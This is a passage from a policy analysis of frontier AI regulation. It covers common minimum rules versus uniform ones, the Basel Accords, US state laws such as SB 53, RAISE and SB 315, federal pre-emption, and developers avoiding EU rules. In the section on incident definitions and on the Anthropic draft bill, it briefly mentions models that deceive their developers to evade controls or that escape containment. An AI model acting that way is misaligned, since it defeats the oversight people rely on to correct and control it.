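Other cases suggest that the trap is only a tendency. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, conclude that EU social policy escaped it "quite regularly", partly because supporters of new laws found treaty articles with easier voting rules or moved the dispute to another arena, such as the Court of Justice. *The Curious Non-Stalemate of EU Trade Policy* similarly observes that the EU kept concluding trade agreements through a system that looks prone to deadlock. OHADA has also revised some of its uniform acts despite needing unanimity. But delay does more harm in some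 fields than in others. An outdated farm subsidy wastes money, while an outdated AI test may miss a dangerous ability that no model had when officials wrote the test.

### Who writes the common text

Delegation gives drafters more influence, and the law professor Paul Stephan doubts that they use it well. In *The Futility of Unification and Harmonization in International Commercial Law*, he argues that the expert groups behind international conventions and model laws are likely to produce either vague norms that do not significantly constrain national decision-makers or precise rules that benefit particular interest groups.

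Drafters of common rules want states to adopt their text, and a clear answer to a disputed question gives some states a reason to refuse, so drafters choose words that each side can read in its own way. When the rules are precise, the details often come from an industry with a lot at stake. Stephan's examples include the convention on international sales of goods, which relies heavily on the word "reasonable", and the Warsaw Convention on air travel, which limited what airlines owed to injured passengers. States adopted many of these texts, and Stephan grants that the unification movement has largely achieved what it set out to do. On his view, a long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a text is good.

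The five states could fall into either pattern. A common rule requiring "appropriate" tests would satisfy both V and Z, and V's regulator could keep accepting the same tests as before. A detailed rule would need people who know how to test frontier models, and many of them work for the developers.

Interest groups can capture national lawmaking too. Linarelli (2002) discusses domestic groups that do this to thwart international improvements, and Lancieri and colleagues' complaint about the capture of Ireland's privacy regulator also concerned a national body. Capture does more harm with a common text, as it would with a joint regulator, because one drafting committee decides for all five states. But safety campaigners also have only one committee to persuade, which helps them if they can afford to take part.

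Stephan insisted in *The Skeptic Speaks* (2002) that he did not blindly oppose unification. For commercial deals, he would give the parties more freedom to choose which country's law governs their contract. That works for an exporter and an importer, who bear most of the consequences themselves, but it would work badly for AI safety because a developer and its customer could choose a lax law and leave the risk with people outside the contract.

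### Learning from different rules

In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues for keeping some variety in bank regulation, because regulators can find out which rules work by watching how banks behave under different ones. They could compare American banks, which face limits on trading for their own profit, with British banks, which must separate their retail business from riskier activities.

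She would prefer experiments in which a regulator randomly assigns different rules to firms. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ran such an experiment on a restriction on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It lifted the restriction for some shares, found none of the bad effects that company managers had predicted, and changed the rule.

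AI makes it easier to compare countries' safety tests, because developers sell the same model in many countries and two regulators can run different tests on it to see which finds more problems. But regulators could learn little from counting accidents in each country, because serious accidents are rare and the model behind an accident in one country may have passed its tests in another.

States can also keep some variety under a common law, for instance by requiring two laboratories to test each model using different methods. A regional rule can still be compared with rules elsewhere, including those in US states such as California that write their own AI laws. Harmonization harms learning most when it specifies how to test models as well as requiring the tests, and when other regions copy it.

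### How the Basel rules spread one mistake

Romano's larger worry is that a common rule can lead everyone to make the same mistake. Her example is the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, which is the owners' stake that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. The first accord, in 1988, required capital equal to 8% of a bank's assets, but less for assets it counted as less risky. A $1,000 loan to a company required $80 of capital, while a $1,000 mortgage required $40. Highly rated mortgage-backed securities, which pay their owners from a pool of mortgages, later required only $16 per $1,000, so the capital behind a $1,000 mortgage could support $2,500 of these securities.

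The low figure for mortgages made some sense in the 1980s, when lenders gave mortgages to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s lenders were also offering subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, because they expected house prices to keep rising. Rating agencies gave securities backed by these loans the same high grades as before, so banks needed no extra capital to hold them. When house prices fell, banks in many countries owned the same troubled assets and tried to sell them at the same time.

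As evidence, Romano notes that banks held more of these securities, and concentrated more heavily on them, than insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which the Basel rules did not cover. In a Yale lecture described in the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), she suggested that without the shared incentive the crisis might have stayed in the United States. The journalist Marc Levinson's *Faulty Basel* (2010) makes the milder charge that international agreements did little to protect against the meltdown, which does not imply that they helped spread it.

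Banks might have made the same mistake without Basel. *Appreciating diversity* summarizes reasons for banks to become alike even without regulation. For example, governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and no single bank suffers all the harm caused by its similarity to the others. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, fault the post-crisis reforms for ignoring this lack of variety. If they are right, removing a common rule would not be enough, and regulators would also have to encourage banks to differ.

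Romano accepts that banks may herd anyway but thinks the accords steered them toward particular investments. She also concedes that American regulators could have required more capital on their own, and that political support for wider home ownership discouraged them from doing so. The freedom to be stricter than a common rule therefore only partly protects against shared error, because a government has to notice the error and want to correct it.

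Some common rules avoid this danger. Romano exempts a simple leverage ratio, which sets the same capital requirement whatever assets a bank holds and so gives it no reason to prefer one asset over another. A general duty to find and reduce serious risks from AI would be similar. A rule that treats a model as safe once it has passed a named test is closer to the Basel system, because every developer would work toward passing the same test and could miss any dangers it overlooks. The Brussels effect can also spread a flawed rule beyond the region that adopted it.

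A common test is sometimes safer than several different ones. Suppose any one test has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. If all five states use the same test, there is a 10% chance that they all miss it. If they use five tests with unrelated weaknesses, the chance that all five miss it falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 41%. Different tests are much safer if one regulator's discovery leads the developer to fix the model for everyone. But if the developer only withholds the model from the states that found the danger, an attacker could still use it from a state that missed it, so the common test is safer.

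Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes that a country wanting to depart from the common Basel standard submit its alternative to other members for review. They would monitor any departure they approved and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the wider financial system. Regulators would also update the common standard periodically, using what they learned from the departures.

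In the five-state example, Z could apply to replace the common test with a stricter one, but this would help only if V could not veto the application. Periodic review has a similar limit, because governments can hold the review on time, fail to agree and keep the old rule. They could avoid this by making the rule expire unless they renew it. If they then failed to agree, each state would return to its own law, and V's market access would be at risk. V originally accepted a rule 2 points above its preference to gain that access. If it still values access as highly, it would now accept a rule at 7, whereas its veto over amendments had limited the group to 6. The drawback is that the states may fail to agree, which would leave V free to return to a weaker rule.

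## The case for a common minimum that allows stricter local rules

Most of the harm in the five-state example came from the ban on exceeding the common rule. Supporters of a third view would drop that ban. They want neighbouring states to agree on a minimum, so that none can attract developers by requiring almost nothing, but they would let each government set stricter rules. Some would harmonize only certain functions, such as how developers report incidents, and leave everything else to each state.

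### A floor of 4 instead of a uniform 4

Acting alone, the five states would choose testing rules of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. Because V had a veto, they could not agree on anything above 4. The effect of agreeing on 4 depends heavily on whether it is a uniform rule or a minimum.

| State | Acting alone | Uniform rule of 4 | Floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| W | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 6 | 4 | 6 |
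| Y | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Z | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The floor raises the average from 5.6 to 6.0, while the uniform rule lowers it to 4.0. Under the floor, only V has to change its law, by making it stricter. The other states also stay free to respond to new dangers. If every state wanted a rule 3 points stricter, V could keep the uniform rule from rising above 6. With a floor, each parliament, including V's, could pass its own stricter law, and the average would reach 8.6 without a group vote.

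These figures assume that X, Y and Z can keep their stricter rules. If competition for developers leads every state to weaken its rules as far as the law allows, all five end up at 4 and the floor does no better than the uniform rule.

They also assume that V would still accept 4. With a floor, a company from V that wants to sell in Z must still meet Z's rule of 9, so V gets less market access for its concession and might refuse to go above 3. The average would then be 5.8, which is still better than no agreement. Mutual recognition would restore V's access by letting a model tested in V enter Z, but Z's rule would then bind only developers based in Z, who would have a reason to leave. A group therefore can't easily promise its members both fully open markets and the freedom to apply stricter rules to models from other members.

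### Several regimes in one region

A common minimum takes away much of what companies hoped to gain from harmonization. A developer may face rules of 4, 6, 7 and 9 in a single region instead of one standard. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI governance, describes how the same system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer repeats assessments and cannot be sure of having complied.

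The paper's remedy is to leave the laws in place and add a shared technical layer, with a common machine-readable description of AI risks. The five states could do something similar by agreeing on one set of tests and letting each government choose its own pass mark. The developer would run the tests once, V would accept a modest result, and Z would require a very good one. This would avoid a lot of repeated work without weakening Z's rule. Romano's worry about shared mistakes would apply again, but Z could protect itself by adding its own tests, though that would add back some of the work.

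*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that coordination will remain loose and spread across many bodies, because no central body has the capacity or authority to run it. It compares AI with fields such as finance, climate and food safety, where no single authority controls the rules.

Critics of floors also fear that a minimum may become a maximum without anyone deciding that it should. Z may keep its rule at 9, but developers can ask why it needs more than its neighbours accept and threaten to launch there last. The floor's gain is small enough for this pressure to erase it. If Z relaxed its rule from 9 to 7, the average would fall back to 5.6. If Z went down to 4, the average would be 5.0, lower than with no agreement.

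### Which functions to share

States that want to share only some functions need a way to choose them. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examined nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. They judged each by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harms that cross borders, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and interoperability (how well different countries' rules and systems work together). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four problems.

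They found strong benefits from international action in five of the areas. Three of these (model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols) are central to most frontier AI laws. The other two are oversight of compute providers, which supply computing power to developers, and content provenance, which means tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, concludes that governments should handle those four areas nationally or internationalize them less.

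The study supports sharing much of frontier safety regulation, but it doesn't establish how strict the shared rules should be or whether states may exceed them. Governments can internationalize incident monitoring by agreeing on a reporting form or by setting up a joint agency with its own powers. The four factors are also reasons to expect cooperation to help, which is weaker evidence than a record of its results.

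Dennis and colleagues wrote about global cooperation, and their arguments don't all apply equally well to a region. Cross-border harm and arbitrage are weaker reasons for neighbours to cooperate when all the developers are outside the region. Uneven capacity is a better reason for regional cooperation, because a member with trained evaluators can help one without, but it doesn't apply if no member has any. As for interoperability, a regional reporting form saves work within the region but gives global developers another form to fill in, unless the region copies one already in use.

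Incident monitoring looks like the best task for a regional group to share. If someone uses a model to attack hospitals in one state, hospitals in neighbouring states need the warning, wherever the developer is based. Shared evaluations would also help, provided developers give the region's evaluators enough access to their models. Joint oversight of compute providers is much less useful to a region with no large data centres.

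### What American states took from one another

One argument for allowing local rules stricter than a common minimum is that governments learn from each other's experiments. The United States is a good place to check whether they do, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety and several states have written their own.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have placed duties on developers, computing cluster operators and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

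Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta trace those changes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An earlier version of RAISE covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, along with cheaper "distilled" models, which developers make by training a small model on a larger one's output. The signed law instead uses California's criteria. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and mainly targets developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. New York also followed California when it lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50 and added loss of control over a model to the risks that developers must consider.

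New York dropped provisions from earlier versions of its law that would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models, required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. It kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, usually 72 hours, while California typically allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

This was copying, because Hochul signed RAISE about three months after Newsom signed SB 53, before anyone could have known whether California's law made models safer. Caroli and Mehta suggest that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", though they use the phrase loosely, since New York could have kept its stricter text without anyone's consent. Once California had settled on a version that the industry could tolerate, legislators elsewhere moved toward it, which is how a minimum standard can become a maximum in practice.

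Legislators did learn what could pass. Caroli and Mehta compared later bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, and none of them revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Legislators may also have learned from each other's drafting. Caroli and Mehta think New York dropped its reference to distilled models because the definition would have missed small but dangerous models that developers might find other ways to build. Legislators could learn both things without seeing a law in operation.

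Illinois shows why letting states set stricter rules can still matter. SB 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, borrows much of California's approach but requires outside audits, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had considered and removed. It also puts duties on the auditors, who may face penalties, and Caroli and Mehta worry that this could discourage independent researchers from doing audits. If a federal law had already made California's SB 53 the maximum, Illinois could not have required audits.

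*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can later use to write better rules. Yet New York and Illinois followed California's example before much of that evidence existed. Singer and colleagues also say that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

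The quality of that evidence is also in doubt, because an experiment teaches little if nobody measures the outcome. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

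Some of the differences between the laws would be easy to study. When a developer reports the same incident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen, officials could compare the two reports and see what the extra time added. In Illinois, they could count the problems that auditors found but the developer's staff missed.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

While the states were legislating, politicians in Washington argued over whether to stop them through pre-emption, which would make a federal rule a ceiling on whatever subjects it covered. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That November, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state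 laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, that effort later stalled in the courts.

The companies first object to the cost of complying with many laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, presented a uniform national standard as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". A fair example is a developer having to report the same incident on two deadlines, under two definitions. One rule would also let a developer know before it trains a model which tests it will have to pass. And because developers sell one model nationwide, a strict California law can in practice govern what Texans may use, even though they can't vote for California's legislators.

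Defenders of state laws reply that Congress might remove working protections and put little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for a strong federal floor that states could exceed. Members of Congress had earlier opposed both a moratorium and the use of federal funding to make states abandon their laws, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected when the Federal Communications Commission moved toward pre-empting state AI laws.

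The similarity of the state laws weakens both arguments. If New York's law largely repeats California's, complying with both costs a large developer little more than complying with one, but little would be lost by replacing both with an equivalent federal law. The states' main loss would be the chance to act on the next issue, as Illinois did with audits.

That chance looked more valuable by the autumn of 2026. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, and Capitol Releases records that the advocacy group Public Knowledge,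 which had opposed the draft, then endorsed the bill. Over the summer, AI agents caused a series of serious incidents, which the September letter cited as grounds for binding standards. These incidents seem to have changed the debate more than any comparison of state laws did.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a sharply critical commentary, explains that the bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, as the July version of FRONTIER would have done, but leave child safety laws alone. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could block a model only by persuading a court, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what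 counts as a safe model. With the states excluded, any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

That combination resembles the uniform rule of 4, except that a legislature that may be slow to act replaces V's veto. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, but those would also be hard to update. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

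*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that, as of early December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would pre-empt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would set very different minimums.

| Proposal | Federal minimum | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|
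| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies |

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Because the bill leaves state laws in force, they would continue to bind developers in the meantime, whereas a pre-emptive law with the same delay could leave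 a gap in regulation.

A floor is harder to apply to real laws than to the five-state example, where a single number measures strictness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident with the states' definitions. The draft was broader in that it did not require actual harm. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include, so neither definition is stricter overall. If Congress protects only "stronger" state laws, developers and states will go to court over which ones qualify. A clause that lets states add duties would therefore be safer than one that requires judges to rank whole laws.

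American experience is better evidence about floors and ceilings than about how a regional group reaches agreement. Congress can impose a minimum on an unwilling state by majority vote, subject to the president's signature, whereas a group that needs unanimity must persuade V.

### Keeping the common rule open to change

Even a common minimum can become outdated. The stricter states can protect themselves by passing new laws, but V will stay at 4 until the group raises the minimum. Developers may treat V as their base. Legislators can reduce this problem when they write the agreement, although each tool has a weakness.

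A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it, puts pressure on a state with a veto. But if the common minimum lapsed, V could go back to 2. Putting the expiry date on any ban on stricter local laws is safer, because if the ban lapses, Z can again set stricter rules and V must still meet the minimum. The June 2026 draft took this approach and would have ended pre-emption after three years. However, a ban passed that June would still have been in force during the summer's incidents and into 2029.

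A review date requires officials to re-examine a rule but does not force anyone to change it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. Most frontier AI laws also require developers to review their safety frameworks, generally once a year. These reviews help keep a company's plans current when the law has fallen behind, but the company decides how much to change.

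A safeguard clause lets one member depart from the common rule in an emergency. Suppose the five states have a uniform rule, and Z's scientists discover that a model which passed the common test can help a novice make a biological weapon. Z could suspend the model at once, notify the others and maintain the suspension while the group investigated. The clause needs a deadline and a way to settle disagreements, or Z could use it to keep out foreign competitors indefinitely. States need the clause less under a common minimum, since Z may already set stricter requirements, but it is still useful if the agreement also promises open markets.

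The fastest tool is a delegated technical annex, a list of thresholds and methods that an agency can amend without reopening the agreement. The choice of threshold can greatly change how many models are covered. The EU places its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. According to Caroli and Mehta, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two, so the lower threshold covered about eighteen models instead of three.

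Numerical thresholds can also miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can designate such a model individually. California considered a procedure under which the attorney general would have reported the danger to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new law to cover smaller developers. That would have given elected politicians more control over who has to comply, but officials can act sooner under the EU's procedure.

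Delegation is also risky because an agency that can tighten an annex quickly can usually loosen it as quickly, and developers will lobby the agency instead of the legislature. The five states could let the agency add tests on its own authority but require a vote of the governments to remove one, though useless tests might then accumulate. V might also refuse this arrangement, since it would give up the veto that kept the common rule at 4.

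## Whether frontier AI developers exploit differences between jurisdictions

Common rules can reduce regulatory arbitrage only if developers engage in it, or would do so if national rules diverged further. If developers would stay anyway, states that harmonize to stop them leaving give up some freedom to legislate and gain little. Developers have often kept products out of Europe because of its laws, usually its privacy law. There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety rule.

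That is only weakly reassuring, because until recently developers had almost no strict safety rules to escape. The EU could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, and California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers' behavior so far may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to stricter rules.

### Five choices open to a developer

A developer can affect which rules it faces by choosing where to incorporate, where to train and release its models, which regulator to answer to, and which voluntary commitments to sign.

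| Choice | What it costs to change | Does a market-access rule remove the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to incorporate | Legal fees and perhaps a larger tax bill, though staff can stay where they are | Yes, for models sold in the territory |
| Where to train | Little if the developer can rent computing power abroad, billions of dollars if it has to build | Only if the rule covers how the developer made the model |
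| Where to release | Lost sales | No, because a developer that stays out of the market escapes the rule |
| Which regulator to answer to | An office in the chosen state that really makes decisions | No, because the developer makes this choice inside the market |
| Which commitments to sign | Closer inspection and some bad publicity | Mostly, because the law behind the commitments still applies |

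Where a developer incorporates matters least for safety law. A developer could register in a lenient state and keep its engineers in San Francisco, but it would still be subject to the EU AI Act if it sold a model in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

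The location of training matters more, because some laws apply only where the training happens. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures, but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place there. The EU has tried to close this gap through the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble, anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model. A safety rule could work the same way, for instance by allowing the sale only of models whose developers had guarded the weights throughout training.

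A developer might instead keep a dangerous model for internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume such a model falls outside the AI Act. The act's preamble exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's European products might therefore be covered. The act would still not apply to a developer with no European business at all.

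### Models withheld from Europe

The best evidence on releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

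GovAI's researchers then used public sources to identify the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but their data end before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

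Meta provided a clear example in July 2024, when it said it would not release a coming version of its Llama model in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", SpaceWar reported. The model would accept images, audio and video as well as text. Meta said the difficulty was complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

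Google also left Europe out when it introduced AI-written search answers in the United States in May 2024. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that companies have explained their hesitation by citing the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Many European policymakers suspected the companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent.

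The pattern of delays fits the companies' explanation fairly well. GovAI found that images, audio and real-time video faced greater barriers than text, as expected if the problem was personal data. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but European software developers could use the same model from the first day. A company trying to avoid a rule about dangerous capabilities would probably have withheld the model from developers too, since its capabilities were the same either way. However, GovAI's method cannot rule out some posturing, because it relies partly on companies' public statements as evidence of their motives.

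The UK kept a privacy law very similar to the GDPR after it left the EU, yet companies withheld fewer models there than in the EU. According to GovAI, this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, similar laws had different results, and regulators could have prevented some of the delays by clarifying the law sooner, without weakening it. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules or because the companies had become more commercial.

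In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) quotes GovAI researcher John Lidiard urging policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. But a delay can mean that a safety rule is working, as when a developer holds back a model that has not finished the required tests. Regulation fails if the withheld model stays on sale elsewhere and its harms cross the border, or if people get it anyway. Fortune (2025) described Europeans using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach blocked tools such as OpenAI's video generator Sora.

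Whether a stricter AI Act would drive developers away depends partly on how much they sell in Europe. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. If the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, that fine would equal 15% of a year's EU sales, and leaving would cost far more. If it earns only 2% there, the fine would exceed a year's EU sales, and the developer might leave rather than risk it.

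### Restrictions from Washington in 2026

GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026. The companies did limit access to some models with advanced capabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organizations.

In June, the United States government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not reliably comply with the restriction. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reports that some Europeans called this a "wake-up call". According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU did not get access until September.

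Anthropic was obeying its own government, not looking for a weaker one, so none of this was arbitrage. It does show how much the home state matters, because a market-access rule lets the EU refuse a model but does not let it obtain one that Washington has restricted. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as booking a holiday, in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). It reached the EU in December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). The three-month gap is weak evidence of a dispute over the law, because companies often launch products country by country. The EU release shows that Meta was still bringing new AI products to Europe more than a year after it rejected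 the EU's code of practice.

### Refusing all or part of the EU's code

Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted it would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe.

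Two weeks later, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the code's chapter on safety and security, and not those on transparency and copyright. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Both companies must still comply with the act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta must do so for all its duties under the act, and Kroet notes that companies outside the code can expect more inspections. But these companies may also choose their own methods and argue for a narrower reading of the act. If the Commission lacks the staff to examine those methods closely,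 refusing the code could become an easy way to face weaker rules.

xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the rest, which shows that a developer can find safety duties easier to accept than copyright duties. Meta refused the safety chapter too, so its refusal is the closest example here of a frontier developer resisting a safety rule. But the Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which all compete with Meta in Europe. If the safety chapter had put its signatories at a serious disadvantage, more developers would probably have refused to sign it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

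### Choosing a regulator under one law

Companies can look for lenient regulators even where every state has the same law. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with one national regulator, its lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. An American company deciding where to put its European headquarters is therefore also choosing who will supervise it, provided that office makes real decisions about data.

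The lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other national regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If they and the lead authority cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, decides by a binding vote. A regulator outside the lead country can take urgent measures on its own territory, though usually for no more than three months.

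Ireland's data protection regulator is the lead authority for Meta, Google and several other large technology companies. Lancieri and colleagues believe the companies captured it, but its record is mixed. In 2023 it did not plan to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Other regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board told it to impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. This supports the charge of leniency but also shows that the other regulators could correct it. In 2024, however, the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did so across the EU, even though it had chosen a supposedly friendly regulator.

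OpenAI's experience shows why a company wants a lead authority. In March 2023 it had no establishment in the EU, so any national regulator could act against it, and Italy's regulator temporarily stopped it from processing Italian users' data. In early 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which gave it Ireland as its lead authority. OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing Dublin, where many technology companies already had their European headquarters. DeepSeek had no lead authority to protect it in 2025, when Italy's regulator moved to ban its model while others only opened investigations.

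Under the AI Act, frontier developers cannot choose which member state supervises their models, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. National authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for testing new systems. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes changes that postpone the deadline for the sandboxes by a year, to August 2027.

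*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* warns that companies may shop among sandboxes, which could happen if national authorities interpret the act differently. Governments have a reason to allow this, because a helpful sandbox makes a country more attractive to AI businesses. But the benefit to a company is limited, because officials cannot relax the act's rules inside a sandbox, and a company that completes the tests still has to prove that its system complies. It can gain protection from fines if it follows the agreed plan and the officials' guidance in good faith, so it could benefit from choosing a country where that guidance is generous.

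Regulatory sandboxes are a secondary problem for frontier safety because they mainly serve companies that build high-risk systems, and small companies get priority. Developers are more likely to exploit differences between jurisdictions in a region that adopts a uniform law like the EU's without a central supervisor. If each of OHADA's 17 members enforced a uniform AI act through its own regulator and accepted the others' approvals, developers could choose which of the 17 regulators to seek approval from.

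### Threats to leave, and whether to believe them

Companies have threatened to leave jurisdictions far more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. In 2025, responding to a British government consultation on copyright, OpenAI urged Britain to relax its law and said developers decide where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

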